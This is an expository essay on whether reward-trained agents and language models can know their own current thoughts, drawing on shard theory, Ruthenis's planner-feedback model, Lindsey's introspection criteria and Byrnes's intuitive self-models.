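# Whether a learning agent can come to know its own current thoughts

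## What it means for an agent to know its own thoughts

Self-knowledge is an agent's knowledge of its own mind, including what it is thinking at a given moment, what it tends to want, and why it chose one thing over another. People believe they have a good deal of it, but philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much they actually have and how they get it. In recent years, researchers have asked the same questions about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word.

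It is harder to see how an agent that learns from reward could know its own thoughts, because reward changes what the agent does but seems to teach it nothing about why it does it. A rat that learns to press a lever for food presumably doesn't also learn an explanation of the habit. Yet people learn from reward too, and they can often say what they are thinking and sometimes what motivates them. Either a dedicated mechanism supplies this knowledge, or the learned parts of the agent can produce it together.

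### How reward builds habits of choice

When a brain or a computer program in training receives reward, a process called credit assignment roughly identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting inclination to seek the friend's company.

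Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, uses this process to explain human values. Its "shards" are learned heuristics, tendencies built by past reward to act or choose in a certain way in certain situations. Pope and Turner give the example of a hungry baby drinking from a pouch of apple juice. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens the computation that ran just before. At this age, that computation is little more than a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her visual field. Juice behind her back has no effect on her, because nothing in her represents juice that she cannot see.

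Meanwhile, the brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. These corrections produce a world model, the agent's learned representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. Once the baby's world model can represent juice behind her, turning round leads to the old reflex, the reflex leads to sugar, and reward now strengthens the turning as well. A planner, the part or process that searches for actions to reach a stated goal, develops later still. Much of it already exists by then, since a brain that predicts the results of its own movements needs only a habit of picking the movement with the right predicted result. Pope and Turner describe the active heuristics as "bidding" on plans. If the world model predicts that a plan ends in juice, the juice heuristic raises the chance that the baby carries it out.

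A heuristic of this kind is active mainly in situations like the ones that formed it. Pope and Turner think this is why people cannot list all their values, because a list made in one situation leaves out whatever that situation does not activate, and nobody can go through every situation. Reward also strengthens the computation that ran, which need not include a description of itself. The baby's heuristic is about juice and need not involve the thought that juice sets off a reward signal, let alone the thought that she is fond of juice.

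*Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes a model in which an agent's heuristics share one world model and a common channel that carries the strength of each heuristic's activation. No pressure in training gives the heuristics a readable summary of how they work, so the planner, which Ruthenis calls general-purpose search, gets only "hunches" about them. Ruthenis has also argued that a planner can see what it is doing only if a separate feedback loop returns a summary of the agent's own thinking to it as input.

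Critics of shard theory say that most of what is true in it had already appeared elsewhere, mainly in work that treats the brain as a predictor or the mind as made of many agents. They also say that it gives no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, so it makes few predictions that an experiment could refute. Even if both criticisms are right, the puzzle about self-knowledge remains, because it depends only on the theory's modest claim that reward can give an agent habits of choice without also giving it a description of those habits.

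### An agent considers a drink

Suppose an agent has two such heuristics. One favours sweet drinks and formed over years of consuming sugar. The other favours health and formed on occasions when the agent looked after itself and felt better for it, or won a doctor's praise. The planner is now working on a plan to fetch a can of lemonade from the fridge. The world model predicts a pleasant taste and, some hours later, a bad night. The sweet-drink heuristic makes the agent more likely to adopt the plan, and the health heuristic makes it less likely.

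The agent might know its *current thought*, namely that it is considering the lemonade. A current thought is whatever an agent is representing or working on at this moment. This one did not exist five minutes ago and will be gone in another five. If the agent pours itself water instead, the thought of lemonade may leave no trace in its behaviour.

Knowing *the heuristics that move it* is a different achievement. A heuristic is a disposition, a lasting tendency that the agent has even when it is not active, so the agent still has its sweet-drink heuristic while asleep. The agent may know that it has the heuristic and still be wrong about whether it is active now, or whether it is the one that will decide the choice. Feeling drawn to the can does not settle the matter, because quite different sets of heuristics can produce the same urge, as Pope and Turner point out about an urge to eat a doughnut.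 Our agent could be reaching for the lemonade out of a habit of accepting whatever a host has bought. If it sincerely explains that it was thirsty, when thirst had nothing to do with it, it has confabulated, which means giving a sincere but false account of one's own mental state or reasons without having access to them.

The agent also has a general picture of itself, or *self-model*, which is the part of its world model that represents its own mind or behaviour. It includes beliefs such as "I have a sweet tooth" and "I usually give in by four o'clock". An agent can learn much of this from external evidence, such as the number of empty cans in its recycling or what its sister says about it.

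An agent can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. One that kept careful records of its purchases could describe its dispositions well without knowing what it was currently thinking. Another might notice each thought as it came but be very bad at explaining why it kept having such thoughts. An experiment in which an agent predicts its own choices is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent can tell what it is thinking now. Likewise, someone who gives a false reason for taking the lemonade may still have been right that lemonade was on their mind.

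### What a self-report has to pass

Suppose the agent says, "I am thinking about lemonade." This might be a lucky guess, a stock phrase, or introspection, meaning that the agent knows its own mental state by a route that depends on that state itself and not only on observing its own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) observe that many orthodox accounts treat immediacy and privileged access as its hallmarks, while rival accounts give both less weight.

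The most usable list of conditions is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state has to meet. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote the criteria for experiments that change a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. They are not specific to language models and apply equally well to the agent at the fridge.

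The description has to be accurate. This is the least demanding of the four requirements, but language models often fail it by claiming knowledge they do not have or denying knowledge they do have. The agent that reports thinking about water while its planner is working on lemonade fails in the same way.

However, an agent can describe itself accurately without inspecting itself. A language model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the network design that nearly all such models use) is correct, but it says so because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its own design. Lindsey therefore asks for grounding, which means that the description must causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. An agent that had learned to recite "I have a sweet tooth" would not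 meet this condition, because it would keep reciting the sentence after the heuristic had faded.

Internality requires this causal influence to run inside the system, without passing through what the system has already said or done. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that an experimenter has steered into an obsession with some concept. After a few sentences the model can recognise the obsession by reading its own text, as any other reader could. Similarly, a model may infer from its odd earlier answers that a user has manipulated it into breaking its rules. The agent that infers its thirst for lemonade from seeing its own hand on the can also fails the condition. Its conclusion may be true and useful, but it depends on the thirst only through what the agent sees its hand doing.

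The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to grasp and to test. Lindsey requires that the report derive from an internal representation of the state as a state (something like "a thought about love"), which forms before or during the report. For example, someone might ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation determines the next word. The report is accurate, depends on the internal state, and was not given away by earlier output, but it fails this criterion because the model registered nothing about its own state before producing the word.

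Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A push towards saying "love" gives the model no particular push towards saying "yes". If it answers yes when it has been pushed towards "love" and no when nobody has interfered with it, some further step must have turned the presence of the thought into information the model could use. Lindsey counts this only as indirect evidence and acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representations.

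Lindsey allows that a system might meet the criteria for introspective awareness only for some of its states and only in some contexts. Introspection itself does not require speech. A person who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspects, and some animals may too. The criteria apply to reports because reports are what an experimenter can check in a language model.

### The comparison with an outside observer

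Another way to test a self-report is to ask whether the agent has privileged access to the fact it reports, meaning that it can learn that fact better than an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas other people must infer it from your face, your words or physiological measurements.

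Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's choice of each next word is. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify the temperature it had used. They counted this as introspection under a deliberately lightweight definition, which requires only an accurate report causally linked to the state it describes. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would also count a subject who got the right answer by reading a thermometer. They found that the model's answers followed the style of its text: it generally reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence, more or less whatever the real setting was. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, judged the temperature just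 as accurately, so the first model had no advantage in judging its own setting.

Song and colleagues care about this because self-reports would be useful if they let people learn things about a system that no external evaluator could tell them. A self-report is no better than an external evaluation if a third party can reach the same answer by the same method.

Under Aoki and colleagues' strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so. Researchers can also test for privileged access by training a second model on the first one's behaviour and comparing how well each predicts what the first will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

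The outcome of such a contest depends a good deal on the observer. A stranger who sees the agent standing at the open fridge can only guess what it has in mind. Its sister, who has watched it do this for ten years, will guess lemonade and nearly always be right. The agent does only slightly better than she does, though it may know its thought in exactly the same way in both cases. So a tie with a good observer does not prove that the agent lacks an inner way of knowing its thoughts, and a win over a poor observer is only weak evidence that it has one.

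*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a language model operates on hidden internal states, so ordinary processing can produce an answer that depends on those states and that nobody could have worked out from the input. For example, an observer who had seen only the question could not have predicted the word "love" from the model with the impulse to say it, yet the model produced the word without recognising anything about itself. For similar reasons, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) holds that accurate behaviour alone often fails to establish introspection, and looks for evidence about the internal process that connects the state with the report.

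None of these tests determines whether an agent has experiences. Lindsey explicitly sets aside the question of subjective experience. Comsa and Shanahan chose their definition so that it would not imply consciousness, but they do not rule out that an AI system might be conscious. The agent at the fridge passes if it registers, through an internal route and before it speaks, that it is thinking of lemonade, whether or not registering this feels like anything.

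## The argument that a planner needs a separate loop to see its own thinking

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Value Formation* that a thought can be inside an agent without being available to the part that plans. The agent at the fridge could therefore have trouble knowing that it is thinking of lemonade, even though the thought is already inside it. Most of the post is about how an agent with many conflicting habits could arrive at coherent values, and the claim about current thoughts takes up a few paragraphs near the end. That claim depends on the post's model of how the parts of a trained agent connect.

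### Why the planner gets only hunches

In the model, a selection process shapes an agent through many small changes. The process could be evolution, reward learning in a brain, or gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their connections. Ruthenis assumes only that the process is greedy, meaning it makes whatever small change helps the agent do better on the next turn and never makes the agent worse now so that it can do better later.

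A heuristic is a function, *h*: *M*ₛ → *A*ₛ, where *M*ₛ is some part of the world model and *A*ₛ is some of the actions open to the agent. The sweet-drink heuristic, for instance, maps the world model's current information about nearby drinks to a recommendation to reach for one. Ruthenis compares heuristics to skills because they contain implicit knowledge of what works.

At first, each heuristic has its own information about the world. A circuit that detects cats contains what cats look like, and another circuit contains what mice look like. But a cat in the room changes the chance of finding a mouse there, so an agent that pools this information predicts better, and selection gradually produces a single world model. The agent also needs a way to settle conflicts between heuristics, because it gains nothing by half reaching for a can and half walking away from it. And if one heuristic should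 act whenever another does, it can respond to the other's activity instead of repeating the same calculations. A shared channel allows both. It carries each heuristic's activation strength as a number, and the agent acts on some function of these numbers. The numbers need not share a scale, and a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 will always lose to a rival whose strength ranges from 30 to 500.

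Ruthenis thinks heuristics face no pressure to communicate anything beyond their activation strengths, because those are enough for coordination. Adding a readable summary of how a heuristic works would not lead to better choices.

The planner comes later. It takes the world model and a problem specification, which lists things in the world model and the values they should have (a cold drink in the hand, say), and returns the actions that would bring the model closest to those values. Selection can connect the planner to the world model and the channel with fairly small changes, because both have consistent formats. Heuristics have no common internal format, so each one would need its own connection. In the fridge example, the planner therefore receives a push of a certain strength towards the can but no reason for it, which is what Ruthenis means by a hunch.

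An agent that ignored its hunches would throw away much of what it had learned about getting reward. In a reply to a comment, Ruthenis describes a person resting in an unfamiliar forest at night who hears crunching nearby and is suddenly alert without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, the person can work out what the alarm was for and use that knowledge in new ways, such as camping away from a noisy waterfall or warning a child who has never slept outdoors. The heuristic that raised the alarm would not be enough for either, because it activates only when the person hears the noise or vividly imagines it.

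### Working out what a heuristic responds to

Selection could either make each heuristic readable or make the planner better at inferring how the heuristics work. Ruthenis expects the latter, because making the heuristics readable would take many small changes to each one.

The planner can collect statistics on when each heuristic activates, which heuristics activate together or suppress each other, and what happens when the agent follows them. It can also run thought experiments. An agent that plans can already represent situations that have not happened, so the planner can present an imagined situation to the heuristics and record how strongly each one activates.

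An invented example shows why the thought experiments matter. Suppose that an agent has come across three drinks, and that one of its heuristics responded to them as follows:

| Drink | Sweetness | Calories | Activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Lemonade | 6 | 300 | 3 |
| Milkshake | 8 | 400 | 4 |

The strength is always half the sweetness and a hundredth of the calories, so the planner can't tell from these figures which one the heuristic responds to. More drinks of the same sort wouldn't help, because their sweetness and calories rise together. The planner therefore imagines a drink with a sweetness of 8 and no calories. If the heuristic responds with a strength of 4, it tracks sweetness, and if the strength is 0, it tracks calories.

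An answer in between would show how much weight each property has. Suppose the strength equals *w* × (sweetness ÷ 2) + (1 − *w*) × (calories ÷ 100), where *w*, the weight on sweetness, is between 0 and 1. The three real drinks give the same strengths whatever *w* is, but the imagined drink gives 4*w*. A response of 3 would mean that sweetness has three quarters of the weight.

This works only if the heuristic receives the imagined drink as the planner intended. An agent that has never encountered artificial sweetener might be unable to represent a very sweet drink without also representing it as high in calories. The heuristic would then respond with a strength of 4 even if it tracked only calories, and the planner would wrongly conclude that the heuristic tracked sweetness.

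Ruthenis accepts that the planner can make mistakes, because it has no independent record of its heuristics to check its conclusions against. He describes a person who enjoys spider pictures and spider facts, lives in a place with very few spiders, and concludes, "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of them, the person is shocked to feel an urge to flee whenever one is near. The person had always had this fear, but it was so rarely active that their self-model left it out.

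Even a correct inference reveals only what a heuristic aims at, and the agent may have the heuristic for a different reason. In Ruthenis's chess example, good play looks much the same whatever the player wants out of the game, so the heuristics refer only to things like pieces and checkmates. An agent that examined them perfectly would learn that they aim at winning, but not whether it took up chess for money or for company. If it gave a reason anyway, it would have to get that reason from somewhere else, and it might well confabulate.

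The planner infers its heuristics much as the agent's sister would, but it has better evidence. She sees only which drink the agent takes, while the planner also detects how strong the health heuristic was before it was outweighed, and can test hypothetical drinks. Such an agent could have privileged access to its own dispositions without ever inspecting a heuristic directly.

### A loop for the planner's own activity

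Ruthenis adds that the planner can also connect to itself. He argues that knowing what you are currently thinking is non-trivial, just as knowing which heuristics you have is, and that the planner therefore needs a feedback loop to summarise its own activity for it.

Without such a loop, the planner at the fridge receives a specification (a cold, sweet drink in the hand), the world model's information about the kitchen, and the pushes from the heuristics. It searches and returns the action of opening the door. None of its inputs represents the fact that it is planning to get lemonade, so the agent has no information to answer with if someone asks what it is thinking. With the loop, the planner's next run also receives something like "currently planning to get lemonade". The agent can then report the plan, put it off, or wonder why it keeps making the same one.

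Ruthenis suspects that in people this loop directly causes self-awareness. He finds this easier to accept than the idea that self-awareness consists in having a concept of oneself in one's world model, since even an agent with a complete diagram of its own architecture might not know what it was thinking.

He also thinks the loop makes people feel certain that they exist. He doesn't explain why, but another passage of *Value Formation* suggests a reason. There he discusses people who discover that something they value, such as spirits, does not exist. He remarks that this can't happen with mental actions, because the working of the system is enough to show that they are real, and he compares this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The same could be true of the loop. A summary may be wrong about what the planner is doing, but if it arrives at all, something is there to receive it.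 This shows that some process is running now, but not that the same process was running yesterday, so it establishes less than people usually feel sure of.

Ruthenis also uses the loop to explain the feeling of free will. An agent with the loop can request a summary of what it is thinking and decide to think about something else. It can do the same with how it has been thinking about its thoughts, and so on. Because it can change whatever it looks at, it feels that it is choosing freely. However, each request takes another run of the planner, which the agent does not perceive while making the request. Ruthenis concludes that the agent can never perceive or control the outermost run, and that this run is what the agent *is*. On this account, an agent perceives the thought it drops and the thought it takes up, but not the process that made the switch. That might explain why some decisions seem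 to come from nowhere, but it does not settle whether anyone actually has free will.

The claim that the planner needs a loop rests mostly on a comparison with heuristics, which is weaker than it looks. Heuristics are hard to read because there are many of them and each works in its own way. This model has only one planner, and the problem specification it receives already uses the world model's terms. For example, "a cold, sweet drink in the hand" is a readable description of what the planner is working on. Selection would only need to copy that description back into the world model with a label marking it as the current plan, which is a much smaller job than describing thousands of heuristics. An agent might therefore know its current thought much more easily than its habits.

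The label is essential, though, because some input has to represent the thought as a thought. In Ruthenis's model, the planner gradually becomes able to influence the problem specifications of its own later runs. An agent that solves a problem in stages has to do something like this, because each stage needs the results of the one before. But if the planner passes on only "the lemonade is in the fridge", the next run gets information about the fridge but none about the agent's thinking. A language model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back has a loop of a sort, but it also needs an input that represents its thoughts as thoughts.

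Ruthenis doesn't explain why selection would produce the loop. One possible reason comes from his replies to comments, where he says that a problem specification includes how long to think and how carefully to track consequences. An agent can't keep to a limit on thinking without keeping some track of its own planning. But a simple timer could stop the search for lemonade without representing what the search was about. The agent needs to know the content of its thoughts only when it has to judge whether they are worth the time.

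### Whether the loop starts a regress

In Ruthenis's version of the argument, a planner needs a loop to know what it is thinking, but higher levels, such as a loop for knowing that it knows, exist only when the agent requests them. This avoids an endless series of loops. An agent that knows it is thinking about lemonade can act on that knowledge without also knowing that it has it.

A summary such as "thinking about lemonade" leaves out almost everything, so it also avoids the problem of fitting a full description of the agent inside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the leading theories of rational agency place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than the environment. These theories tend not to cover reasoning about oneself, because they treat the agent as made of different stuff from the things it reasons about. A real agent is part of the world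 it models. If its world model had to include a complete copy of the agent, that copy would include the world model, which would include another copy, and so on, and the agent would never have enough room.

However, the summary will always be slightly late. By the time the planner receives "currently planning to get lemonade", it has moved on to processing the summary, so the agent learns from the loop what it was thinking a moment ago. This hardly matters for a plan that takes several minutes to carry out, but a very brief thought might be over before the agent can register it.

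The delay also makes it less plausible that one level of thinking is permanently hidden. If the agent reuses a single planner, the run that requests one summary can be the subject of the next, which arrives a moment later. Some of the agent's thinking is unperceived at any given moment, but no part of it has to stay that way. Ruthenis instead writes as if each request created a new planner on top of the old one, with the topmost always out of sight.

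### Whether there is a single planner to summarise

A loop can summarise the planner's activity only if planning happens in some identifiable part of the agent. In the comments on *Value Formation*, one critic who favours shard theory doubts that it does. He expects the planner to be a set of heuristics that happen to be useful for many goals. These might include checking recent memory for anything relevant to the goal, or coming up with five possible outcomes and letting the other heuristics bid on them. Ruthenis replies that the planner uses such heuristics but does not consist of them, because it is a systematic way of drawing on the agent's explicit knowledge. He leaves open where it first develops. It could grow out of the mechanism that settles conflicts between heuristics, inside one particular heuristic, or inside the world model as part of the agent's model of a human being.

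Elias Schmied takes the doubt further in an essay on human agency. He argues that what looks like long-term planning is a collection of separate, fairly superficial behaviours that people learn from each other. One reader objected by describing how they had prepared to move to Britain. They had chosen a visa, asked to graduate on a date that left time for other travel, read about earlier applications to estimate their chance of success, and written the application to suit the officials who would mark it. Schmied answered that someone who can do all this must at some point have absorbed most of the necessary facts and tricks because they wanted to be diligent, or to be the sort of person who gets things done. By contrast, he had often heard the name of the Congo's capital but could not recall it offhand, because he had never cared enough to remember it.

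Another reader pointed out that someone locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game without anyone to imitate. Schmied agreed, but he thinks people can learn this way only when feedback comes as quickly as it does in solitaire. A more sympathetic reader proposed that chess players pick up the idea of looking several moves ahead from other people, then discover by playing which ways of looking ahead work. This mixed account seems to fit the examples best. It is also compatible with something like Ruthenis's planner, because a person might build a general ability to plan from parts borrowed from other people.

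If planning is a collection of separate habits, a loop would have no single activity to summarise. Ruthenis's argument about heuristics would also apply to planning itself, since each planning habit could work without being readable by the others. But habits that people learn from each other often come with a description in words. As one of Schmied's readers suggested, children may learn to examine their own thinking when a teacher tells them to solve a problem step by step and check their work for mistakes. To check their reasoning, they need access to it in some form, whether on paper or in memory. Social learning might therefore give people a feedback loop without evolution having had to build one for the purpose.

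### What makes a world model explicit

The argument also needs a contrast between the world model, which the planner can read, and the heuristics, which it can't. The critic of *Value Formation* asks what this contrast amounts to. If a network has a circuit that detects cats, and that circuit connects to one that stands for animals, does the network have an explicit world model or just two circuits and a connection? Ruthenis answers that knowledge is explicit when the planner can use it flexibly, for example by building it into a plan in advance or applying it by analogy to an unfamiliar situation. He then defines the world model as whatever is consciously accessible and consistently formatted. He admits that this definition is roughly circular and accepts the consequence.

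The circularity weakens the argument somewhat. If "explicit" just means "available to the planner", then the planner can read the world model by definition, and the definition can't be used to predict which parts of a real agent will be readable. Heuristics could turn out to be partly explicit, and so could the planner's own activity.

The critic also thinks that predictions can be as opaque as urges. People often sense that someone is angry with them, for example, without being able to say what gave them that impression. Ruthenis's explanation is that when someone imagines a situation in detail, the heuristics react as if it were real, and the world model takes their reaction into account. The person in the forest expects an attack partly because the imagined crunching has set off the alarm. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because if every prediction that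 people can't explain is attributed to a heuristic, no such prediction can be evidence that the world model itself is hard to read.

### Whether training would leave the heuristics unreadable

Ruthenis has not proved that heuristics are under no pressure to become readable, and he lists such a proof as work still to be done. His critic distrusts the whole method of reasoning about what selection would favour. Ruthenis replies that he tried to consider only which small change would help from a given starting point, not which design would be best overall. He also concedes that the balance between readable heuristics and a planner that infers their workings depends on the training scheme. Long training episodes, or many steps of computation in a row, would give the planner more opportunity to infer how the heuristics work. He still expects inference to become dominant at some point in any scheme,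 but says he would want detailed data on this.

The critic expects heuristics to become more readable than Ruthenis allows, partly because they will probably share machinery, and sharing requires compatible formats. An agent that likes both juice and milk, for example, has no use for two separate ways of grabbing a cup. Ruthenis agrees that heuristics will have a common format for inputs and outputs, but he points out that this doesn't label the inside of a heuristic with its purpose. Someone who wanted to know what a heuristic would do in a new situation would still have to observe it.

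A more serious objection is that an agent could learn to predict its own heuristics. The critic describes an agent that plans only to leave a grocery store, but stops to stare at the doughnuts as it passes them. If the agent constantly learns to predict what it will observe next, it will learn from this prediction error and come to predict when its doughnut heuristic is about to activate. Learning might even make the heuristics themselves more predictable, since that would reduce prediction errors.

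Ruthenis replies that such an agent models its heuristics from the outside, using what they make it do, and that the heuristics themselves have not become readable. That defends his claim as he stated it. But for the agent's self-knowledge, it hardly matters whether the heuristic has become readable or something else has learned to model it. Either way, the agent represents its own weakness for doughnuts, and its planner did not have to search for that representation. The critic also had in mind a network that learns to predict part of its own internal activity as well as what it will see, and such a network would not be limited to outside evidence about itself.

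Simple self-knowledge of this sort probably develops early and easily. An agent can readily predict that it is more likely to crave a cookie when it is hungry or has just seen one, and the prediction is useful if it has to anticipate its own behaviour. A network that has learned from human writing has a further advantage, because it already has concepts such as addiction to apply to itself. Planning around a craving is harder. To hide the cookies from itself, an agent has to represent the craving, predict when it will come, and find an action now that will defeat it later. Even so, this only requires a world model that includes the agent's own habits.

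But an agent can predict its cravings without knowing what it is thinking. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophical paper, considers someone who predicts that they will lose. Their prediction is an ordinary belief that happens to be about themselves, based on the kind of evidence they could use to predict anyone's loss. A predicted craving is the same kind of belief, and an agent could predict its sister's craving on the same grounds. It might correctly predict at breakfast that it will want a cookie at four o'clock, and then at four o'clock be unable to notice that it is thinking about one. To notice this, it would need to represent its own internal activity as it happens. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that prediction and reward can produce such a representation without a separate loop.

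## The argument that prediction and reward can produce a self-model

Byrnes makes his case in *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of eight blog posts about how the brain comes to represent itself. He starts from predictive learning, in which an agent builds a world model by constantly correcting its predictions. Byrnes thinks the agent also learns about its own mind through this general-purpose process, because its thoughts affect what happens next.

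### Why a predictor would model its own thoughts

A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, which helps her predict what a car will do once it has appeared. Her brain then learns to predict when the concept itself will become active, so she comes to expect cars whenever she sees a street. If she could only watch, she would think of cars only when she saw one or something connected with one, and the outside world would explain all these thoughts. But an agent that can act and direct its own attention also thinks about cars when there are none around, as it may suddenly want to go for a drive or feel anxious about cars. Nothing in the street predicts these thoughts, so the agent can anticipate them only by modelling what is going on in its own head.

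Byrnes gives a simpler version of the argument. He thinks about pencils only some of the time, and when he does, he is more likely to talk about them, look at them or pick one up. A predictor that leaves out whether he is thinking about pencils will therefore make worse predictions.

The advantage can be large. Suppose that our agent is thinking about lemonade on half of its visits to the kitchen. It opens the fridge on 90% of those visits and 10% of the others, so on half of all visits. Without any other clue, a world model that can represent the thought will correctly predict whether the agent opens the fridge on 90% of visits, compared with 50% for a model that can't.

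Some philosophers who treat the brain as a predictor argue in a similar way. Their view, *predictive processing*, is that the brain mainly works to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it observes. As *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* explains, such a brain has to model the causes of its sensations, and the agent is one of those causes. *Why should any body have a self* illustrates this kind of modelling with a brain that estimates a location from two samples, the first suggesting *a* and the second *b*. Sticking to *a* would ignore the second sample and switching to *b* would discard the first, so the brain should choose a location in between, depending on how it weighs the old evidence against the new. An agent that models itself this way has an estimate of itself, which can be wrong like any other.

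One of Byrnes's readers objected that his argument shifts from predicting what the senses will pick up to predicting which concepts will be active, and that the second doesn't always help with the first. An agent that wants to go for a drive will probably see a car soon, but one that is only anxious about cars may not. Another reader answered that the brain may simply learn to predict all the activity that reaches its neurons, since nothing in that activity shows whether it began in the senses or elsewhere in the brain. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how the brain's parts connect, and much of the argument depends on it.

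### Thinking of an apple and thinking that an apple is on one's mind

Byrnes next argues that the cortex, the large outer part of the brain, can handle roughly one thought at a time. People can't make sense of a legal document and try to remember a friend's name at the same instant, though they can switch between the two quickly. He compares the cortex to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial network that stores many patterns but can settle into only one at a time.

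He counts a legal document and a song in the head as a single thought, because they occupy different parts of the cortex. Two songs would need the same part, so they can't play in the head together. A reader complained that "one thought at a time" is true by definition if everything in the mind at a given moment counts as one thought. Another, who plays Irish music in a group, described having to imagine the next tune while still playing the current one. The limit is evidently not strict, but the argument only requires that thinking about one thing usually rules out thinking about most others, which a predictor could learn.

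According to Byrnes, people represent this regularity as a container called awareness. They can think "a squirrel is in my awareness" just as they can think "a squirrel is in my glove compartment". Any thought can be in the container, but only one at a time, which is roughly how the cortex works.

Byrnes writes S(apple) for the thought that an apple is in awareness. The S marks it as self-reflective, meaning that it is a thought about another thought. The thought "apple" is about a piece of fruit, whereas S(apple) is about the cortex processing the idea of that fruit. S(apple) is therefore an internal representation of a state as a state, as Lindsey's last criterion requires.

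The thought of an apple and the thought "the apple is on my mind" both need the cortex, so the agent can't have them at the same time. To think the second, it has to stop thinking about just the apple and switch to a thought that combines the apple with awareness. Strictly speaking, "I am now thinking only about the apple" is false whenever the agent thinks it. The agent instead knows what it was thinking just before. The agent at the fridge, for example, can think of lemonade, then think that lemonade is on its mind, then return to the lemonade, all within about a second.

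### The record of the last half-second

Even that record is not entirely accurate. Byrnes gives the example of someone saying "smile" over 0.4 seconds. For the first 0.15 seconds, the listener has heard too little to make out the word, and several incompatible interpretations are weakly active in the brain. By 0.3 seconds, the brain has settled on "smile". Yet a listener asked immediately afterwards will describe hearing "sm-" at the start, "-mi-" in the middle and "-ile" at the end, as if the beginning had been recognisable when it was heard.

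The brain has one history of the interpretations that were active at each moment and another, put together with a little hindsight, that is its best account of what happened in the world. People ordinarily think of these as a single stream of consciousness. Byrnes therefore thinks the question of what the listener was really experiencing after 0.1 seconds has no correct answer. People seldom notice the problem because the two histories hardly differ over several seconds.

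One reader tried the experiment with recorded conversation, including slowed-down audio, and did not remember understanding the start of a word before hearing the rest. He suspected that people give the answer Byrnes describes only because it is the natural thing to say. If he is right, they are answering carelessly rather than misremembering. Either way, their first answer is a poor guide to what happened in their minds over so short a time.

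### How thoughts about thoughts acquire value

An agent that can think S(lemonade) may still rarely do so. What it thinks next depends partly on what Byrnes calls valence, a number that the brain assigns to each thought. In his earlier post *Valence & Normativity*, he gives the example of lying in bed and thinking "I'm gonna get up". If the valence is positive, the thought stays and he probably gets up, but if it is negative, another thought replaces it, most likely one that involves staying in bed. A plan's valence can also depend on how it is described. Going to the gym may be attractive as a way of keeping a New Year's resolution but unattractive as a visit to somewhere loud, cold and smelly.

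Self-reflective thoughts get their valence the same way other thoughts do. Byrnes thinks that when one thought often leads to another, the first takes on some of the second's value through temporal-difference learning. S(homework), roughly "I'm focusing on my homework", easily leads to the thought that other people might find out and be impressed, or that a resolution is going well. A thought within the homework, such as "what's the square root of 121 again?", leads to such thoughts less readily.

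Temporal-difference learning is a method of estimating how good a situation is from the situation that comes next. After each step, it moves the old estimate some way towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new situation. For a thought *s* followed by a thought *s*′, the rule is:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the estimated value and *r* is any reward that arrives in between. The learning rate, *α*, controls the size of each update, and the discount, *γ*, makes later value count for less. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate.

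Suppose that S(homework) starts with a value of 0 and leads to the thought of a successful resolution, which has a value of 1. There is no direct reward, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0.9. The first two updates are:

- First update: 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.09
- Second update: 0.09 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.09) = 0.171

After *n* updates the value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so it reaches about 0.59 after ten and never exceeds 0.9. The agent has come to like the thought that it is doing its homework, although that thought has never itself brought any reward.

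This calculation keeps the value of the successful resolution fixed at 1. In a real agent, that value would also change, and would tend to fade if nothing rewarding ever followed. Byrnes thinks innate drives ultimately sustain such values, and that some of these drives respond to thoughts as well as to outside events. For example, a person lying in bed might find it rewarding just to think of something that suggests other people admire them.

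The value can also come from what the thought is about. A tired person finds "I'm going to go to sleep now" attractive because it brings to mind a soft pillow, even if they think their best self would keep working.

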